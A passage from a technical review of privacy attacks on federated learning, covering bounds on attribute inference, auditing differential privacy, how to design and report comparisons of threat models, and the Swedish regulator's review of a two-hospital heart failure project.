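In the first row, the gradient reveals nothing, so the adversary can only guess and succeeds 17% of the time. The shortcut gives an upper bound of nearly twice that. It fails entirely for secrets with two possible values, because it divides by log₂ 1, which is zero. Li and colleagues say they use the inequality to understand defences, not to derive tight bounds.

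The numerical solution for the bound can be exact. Guo and colleagues simulated randomised response, in which a person sometimes reports a random answer instead of the true one. When there were ten equally likely answers and the bound was computed from the exact mutual information, the best attack matched it.

For real training, the harder problem is finding the mutual information. One approach is to limit the information that the noisy gradient can reveal about the original gradient, since it can't reveal more than that about the secret. If the gradient has length at most C and each value gets noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is C²/(2σ²) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With Li and colleagues' default clipping length of 2 and noise of 0.1, that is 200 nats, or about 290 bits. This limit is useless for a one-bit secret such as a record's sex, because it covers every fact about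 the gradient.

Guo and colleagues got a tighter result by considering only what changes with the secret. They trained a model to predict warfarin doses, and the adversary tried to infer which of three versions of a gene a patient had. For each patient, they trained the model three times, once with each version, and measured how much the parameters differed. At a noise level where ε was about 2, their bound limited the advantage to about 0.1. Always guessing the most common version is right 37% of the time, so the adversary could be right at most 43% of the time. The bound of Swanberg and colleagues, using ε alone, would allow about 81%.

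Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when a few runs leak everything. If a secret has six equally likely values, and a system reveals it in one run out of a hundred and leaks nothing in the rest, the mutual information is only 0.026 bits. Fano's inequality then gives a low upper bound on the adversary's overall success rate, but in the runs that leak, the adversary knows the secret.

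### Auditing one attribute

An audit approaches the worst case from below. The auditor builds the strongest adversary it can, measures how well it does, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the result. Li and colleagues did this for a single field of a record, with the Adult census data. Their game runs like this:

1. The adversary picks a record and knows all its fields.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads it leaves the record alone, and on tails it changes one field to another value at random.
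3. The challenger computes the gradient of that single record on the current model, clips it and adds noise.
4. The adversary sees the noisy gradient and guesses whether the challenger changed the field.

The adversary measures the distance between the noisy gradient and the gradient that the unchanged record would give. A large distance suggests that the record was changed. Repeating the test over many runs gives false positive and false negative rates at every threshold, and the audit's result is the largest ε that these rates imply.

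A typical record is a poor test because changing one field may barely affect its gradient. Li and colleagues therefore searched for an artificial record whose gradient changes as much as possible. In 5,000 runs, the scores for the changed and unchanged versions overlapped less for this record than for a randomly drawn one.

Even so, the measured ε was far below the theoretical one, which covers the whole record. The theoretical ε was about 16 to 26 times the measured one, or 1.14 to 1.86 times the number of attributes in the Adult data (14). The ratio was smallest at a clipping length of 1.5 and largest at 4. Li and colleagues see this as support for tolerating a large ε when the concern is attribute inference.

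That conclusion needs caution, because the measured value is a lower bound from one attack. The distance score collects noise from every value in the gradient, although the field affects the gradient in only a few known directions. Suppose changing the field moves the gradient by 10 standard deviations of the noise. The best test measures only along the line between the two possible gradients, and its separation is 10. The distance score's separation is at most about 1.8, because the audit's network has at least 1,600 parameters. A better test could therefore find a larger ε with the same crafted record.

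The theoretical value isn't reliable either. Li and colleagues calculate it with a standard formula for Gaussian noise that is valid only for ε below 1. At a clipping length of 2 and noise of 0.1, the formula gives an ε of 96.9, but the exact condition in Lowy and colleagues' paper gives about 284. The gap between audit and theory at this setting is about three times wider than reported. The audit also covers only one training step, and leakage grows with every round the adversary observes.

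### Secrets that many records share

Noise that hides one record may barely hide a fact that the whole batch shares, as the section on batch size showed, and the bounds based on ε weaken in the same way. If an adversary has to guess whether a batch contains 16 women or 16 men, with both equally likely and ε = 1, the bounds limit its success rate only to 99.99999%. Practical membership privacy and the per-attribute audit do not cover this case either, since both concern a single person's record.

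Fano's inequality covers shared secrets because it makes no assumption about how many records carry them. But it needs a limit on how much information the gradient reveals about the secret, and the noise that hides one record gives only a weak limit for a large batch.

If the guarantee instead covers a client's entire contribution, the bound of Swanberg and colleagues applies to that contribution as it would to a single record. An adversary choosing among six equally likely ranges would then succeed at most 35% of the time at ε = 1, however many records the client holds. Even a client's entire contribution can be too small a unit to protect. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of language models trained on internet text, where a guarantee for each document does not protect a person whose details appear in several.

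## Designing and reporting a comparison of threat models

A researcher comparing threat models should start by choosing one real system and listing who could see its gradients and what each observer would plausibly know.

### Who could be watching

| Observer | What it sees | Training settings | Likely shadow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every update from the clients it picks | Knows them, because it usually sets them | Public records of the same kind |
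| Server behind secure aggregation | The sum of the updates, and usually who took part | Same as the server | Same as the server |
| Fellow participant | The shared model after each round, and so the others' combined update | Knows the agreed settings | Its own records, often the closest match anyone has |
| Eavesdropper | Any traffic it can read, which encryption may reduce to nothing | May have to guess the batch size and step size | Public records |

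Published threat models differ even for the same observer. *GUIDE* (2025) and *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) both assume an honest-but-curious server, and both call that realistic. In *GUIDE*, the server knows the learning rate, batch size and number of local steps, and holds shadow data that resemble the victim's. In the other paper, the server knows nothing about how the client's data are distributed. Each assumption could be right for some system, since photographs of everyday objects are easy to find and records of patients with a rare disease are not. A threat model should therefore say where the shadow data would come from. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) does this for a contest in which teams attacked models trained on genomic data, arguing that an adversary could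 buy similar data from brokers.

That paper describes its adversary, a coordinator colluding with one client, as a "realistic worst case". But its attack only queries the clients' models and doesn't use their parameters, which a server that averages models normally has. A real coordinator could therefore know more, so a label such as "worst case" can't replace a list of what the adversary knows.

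### Adding one thing at a time

One threat model contains another if its adversary knows everything the other adversary knows. The threat model with an ordinary server contains the one with a server behind secure aggregation, because the ordinary server can add up the updates itself. It doesn't contain the one with a fellow participant as the adversary, because the participant has private records of its own. A threat model in which the server colludes with that participant contains both.

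Nested threat models let a researcher attribute a rise in attack success to one cause. Suppose several hospitals train a model together, and an adversary wants to know whether a particular patient at one of them has diabetes. Each row of this table adds one thing to the row above it.

| Step | What the adversary gains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The sum of all the hospitals' updates in one round, plus 1,000 public shadow records |
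| 2 | The target hospital's own update for that round |
| 3 | The target hospital's updates from 19 more rounds |
| 4 | 5,000 patient records from a colluding hospital |
| 5 | The exact defence the target hospital uses |
| 6 | Every record at the target hospital except the patient's |

Step 6 is the informed adversary of differential privacy. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses a slightly different version, in which the adversary knows the batch size and the sum of all the other records' clipped gradients in every round. The paper makes this unrealistic assumption to simplify the analysis.

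In some pairs of threat models, each adversary has a capability the other lacks. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack by a malicious server that changes the model's parameters but has no shadow data and knows only the range of each input. A passive server with 10,000 shadow records has more data but can't change the parameters, so a difference in the two servers' success could come from the tampering or from the data. Adding a passive server without shadow data and a malicious server with shadow data lets the researcher vary the tampering and the data separately.

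### What to hold fixed

The secret, private data, baseline guess and tuning effort should be the same for every threat model. The adversaries should also attack the same batches, which makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose one adversary is right in 70% of 5,000 runs and another in 72%. If each had its own runs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.9 percentage points, so the two-point gap would be weak evidence. If both attack the same batches and exactly one of them is right in 6% of the runs, the standard error is 0.35 points and the gap is almost six standard errors.

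The same logic applies to shadow data. The 1,000 records given to a stronger adversary should include the 100 given to a weaker one, so that a lucky small sample doesn't make extra data appear to weaken the attack. The researcher should then repeat the whole comparison with fresh samples.

Valadi and colleagues set a good example for tuning. For every image network they attacked at full size, they used the same automated search over the attack's settings and ran the attack from 30 different random starting points.

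### One factor, then pairs

With four factors (prior, shadow data, rounds and batch size) at three levels each, a full grid has 81 settings. Changing one factor at a time from a default takes nine. Also varying every pair of factors together, with the other two at their defaults, takes 33, because each of the six pairs adds four settings to the nine.

Some of these settings take almost no extra compute to vary. A run that records twenty rounds already contains the runs with one and five rounds, and a researcher can change the prior after computing the attack's scores. Pairs of settings that take much more compute are worth testing together where there is a reason to expect an interaction. The number of rounds may interact with the amount of shadow data, since a classifier trained on few records may handle the later gradients badly. It may also interact with batch size, because extra rounds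 can add little when batches are large.

The following numbers are invented. They show the TPR at 1% FPR for nine adversaries in the diabetes example.

| Shadow records | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 22% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 30% | 58% |

In the grid, an adversary with twenty rounds and 10,000 records reaches a TPR of 58%, but a researcher who starts from the weakest adversary and changes one factor at a time would miss this. Going from one round to twenty alone lowers the TPR from 5% to 4%, and going from 100 records to 10,000 alone raises it from 5% to 10%. From these results, the researcher would conclude that neither factor matters much and, by adding the two changes, expect a TPR of about 9% for an adversary with both.

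Extra rounds add 48 percentage points for an adversary with 10,000 records and nothing for one with 100. Averaging each column hides this difference, because the averages rise from 8% to 20% to 30%, which suggests that extra rounds help every adversary.

The 4% reflects a poor attack, since it is lower than the 8% for five rounds. The researcher should fix the attack, or at least report 8% for that threat model. The gain from rounds grows with the amount of shadow data, so limiting the number of rounds mainly protects against adversaries with a lot of shadow data. The TPR is still rising steeply towards the bottom right corner, so 58% is not an upper limit.

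Finally, the researcher should identify which cells of the grid match real observers. A partner hospital that can use 1,000 of its own patients and sees all twenty rounds falls in the 29% cell. An outsider who has collected 100 records and intercepted one update falls in the 5% cell. If nobody could plausibly collect 10,000 suitable records, the bottom row is useful for testing a defence but is a poor measure of the risk today.

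### How precise the numbers are

Suppose each cell of the grid comes from 5,000 runs, half of them with patients who have diabetes. A 1% FPR then means 25 false alarms in 2,500 negative runs. The standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,500) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

so a 95% interval extends about 0.4 points either way, from 0.6% to 1.4%.

This uncertainty can shift the TPR by several percentage points. In the model with two normal curves and a separation of 2, the TPR is 37% if the true FPR is 1%, but 30% if it is 0.6% and 42% if it is 1.4%. Sampling error from the 2,500 positive runs adds only about two points either way. Estimating the FPR to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 negative runs.

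These figures assume independent runs, but runs often share models, records or people. If the 2,500 negative runs are split evenly across five trained models, and false alarms on the same model have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the estimated false-alarm rate is six times as large. The 2,500 runs then give as much information as about 420 independent ones, and the interval around 1% widens from ±0.4 to ±1 percentage point.

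User inference on the CREMA-D recordings has the same problem with people. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per seed, which suggests a standard error of at most 1.6 points. But the private data contained only 15 speakers. If the success rate varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 20 points, because some voices are much easier to recognise, the standard error is about five points regardless of the number of trials. A report should therefore give the number of models, people and records as well as the number of trials.

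Repeating the experiment with different seeds captures some of this variation, but with only five seeds, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.24 standard deviations either way. Li and colleagues' PCA attack on noisy census gradients had a mean TPR of 73% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the interval runs from about 52% to 94%. The interval for its mean AUROC of 0.98 extends only about 0.014 either way. The AUROC is precise enough to compare with other attacks, but the TPR could differ by 20 points between sets of seeds without any change in the threat model.

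### Unfair comparisons

Several common comparisons mix the effect of knowledge with something else.

- Different baselines. Suppose an adversary who knows that 68% of patients are men is right 72% of the time, and one who assumes equal numbers is right 65% of the time. Measured against their own baselines of 68% and 50%, their advantages are 0.13 and 0.30, so the adversary who is wrong more often looks stronger. Against a common baseline of 68%, the second adversary's advantage is zero.
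- Different numbers of possible answers. Suppose an adversary scores each candidate, and the right one scores one standard deviation higher on average. It will pick the right candidate 76% of the time out of two, 49% out of five and 23% out of twenty. The evidence is equally good in all three cases. Advantage doesn't correct for this, since it falls from 0.52 with two candidates to 0.19 with twenty.
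- Average records against chosen ones. Li and colleagues drew random batches for their main experiments but crafted a record for their audit. The gap between such results combines the adversary's extra knowledge with the choice of an exposed target. A target that suits one side is also unfair. Valadi and colleagues took the most exposed of five photographs, judged by attacks on one network, and used it for every network. They acknowledge that this may have favoured that network's weaknesses.
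- A tuned strong adversary against an untuned weak one. Li and colleagues chose their random forest in a test with 1,000 shadow records, then also used it for adversaries with 100. A simpler classifier with fewer settings to learn might have done better with so few records, which would narrow the gap.

A short statement for each threat model lets a reader spot most of these problems. The following example, with invented details, is for the partner hospital in the grid.

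| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observer | A partner hospital that follows the protocol |
| Secret | Whether one patient has diabetes (two answers) |
| Choice of target | Random patients, the same ones for every adversary |
| Prior and baseline | True share known; best prediction from the patient's known fields, learned from the same shadow data |
| Shadow data | 1,000 of the partner's own patients |
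| Observed rounds | The first 20, each covering five local passes over the data |
| Batch size | 16, known to the adversary |
| Defence | None |
| Tuning | 50 settings per adversary, chosen on held-out shadow patients |
| Evidence | 5,000 runs, 20 trained models, 25 false alarms at the threshold |

### What each threat model is for

Realistic threat models are suited to deciding whether to use a system, and worst-case ones to testing a defence. Li and colleagues similarly recommend estimating practical risk with a shadow data set of reasonable size and a limited number of rounds, and designing defences against an adversary who has the gradients of single records and side information about those records.

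A defence that stops a realistic adversary may have stopped only that adversary's particular attack. If an adversary who knows every record but one succeeds, that is a reason to improve the defence, but it doesn't show that anyone could attack the system in practice. Someone can store gradients now and attack them years later with better methods and more shadow data, so a realistic threat model for medical records should include adversaries somewhat more capable than today's.

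### The Swedish hospitals

The choice of threat model had practical consequences for the Swedish heart failure project mentioned in the section on recovering single records. The project got no extension after the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed it. IMY advised the two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, during a pilot in autumn 2022 and published its reasoning in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* ("Federated machine learning between two healthcare providers", 2023). The providers tested the system without real patient data.

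According to Valadi and colleagues, IMY found that gradient inversion could expose patients' data. IMY's own report names two other attacks, membership inference and model inversion. The adversary in that report is one of the hospitals, which has the trained joint model and its own patients' records. The hospitals estimated that an attack would take intent, specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks of work, and might still fail. IMY's *English Summary* calls an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY concluded that the hospitals could be disclosing personal data to each other. Such disclosure requires a legal basis, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret.

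IMY describes how the attacks would work but gives no success rates. Its adversary is also too weak in one respect. Each hospital receives the joint model after every exchange, and if the server takes a plain average, either hospital can work out the other's parameters by subtraction, as in the two-hospital example at the start. The partner hospital then sees everything the server sees and also has real heart failure patients as shadow data, which makes it the strongest observer in this system. Secure aggregation wouldn't help, because with two participants each can subtract its own contribution from the sum.

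In another respect, IMY overestimates the adversary. In the model inversion attack it describes, the adversary adjusts a made-up patient's details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a model that has learned that age and earlier stays raise the risk will give a high score to a very old patient with many earlier stays, whether or not that patient exists. Comparing the attack with a baseline would reveal this, because an adversary could produce similar profiles from its own patients.

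The case also bears on Domingo-Ferrer's doubts about how worrying such attacks are. He argues that membership inference is rarely conclusive, because someone else with the same known details may be the person in the data. IMY's example is a woman of 67 with blood group AB. If 40 women in the region fit that description and one of them is in the data, even a perfect attack leaves only a 1 in 40 chance that she is the adversary's neighbour. However, a hospital that has treated the same patient may know enough details to single her out. Everyone in this data set also had heart failure, and Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a condition when everyone in the data has it.

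He also objects that an adversary who reconstructs records from gradients can't tell a real record from a plausible invention without the original data. The attack in *No More Guessing* aims to make reconstructions verifiable, but it requires the server to tamper with the model, and neither hospital could do that while following the protocol.

His argument that properties of a whole data set reveal little about individuals holds for the hospitals, because each has many patients. Attacks that infer a secret shared by a whole batch, such as the patients' sex, have high success rates, but they are therefore less relevant here than attacks that infer one patient's diagnosis.

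The main disagreement is about the standard of proof. IMY considered it enough that disclosure could not be ruled out. By that standard, one threat model in which an attack works is sufficient, however many other attacks fail. Domingo-Ferrer asks whether attacks allow firm conclusions about people under real conditions. He warns that treating every possible leak as a breach pushes developers towards defences such as differential privacy, which can cut accuracy by ten points or more. The size of the risk matters only under his standard, so only there can a careful comparison of threat models change the conclusion.

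Citing a 2026 government inquiry, Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish officials increasingly see federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided someone assesses the specific risks. For the heart failure project, such an assessment would need to measure how often a partner hospital with all the exchanged parameters could identify a patient or infer a diagnosis, and how much of that it could have guessed from its own records alone.
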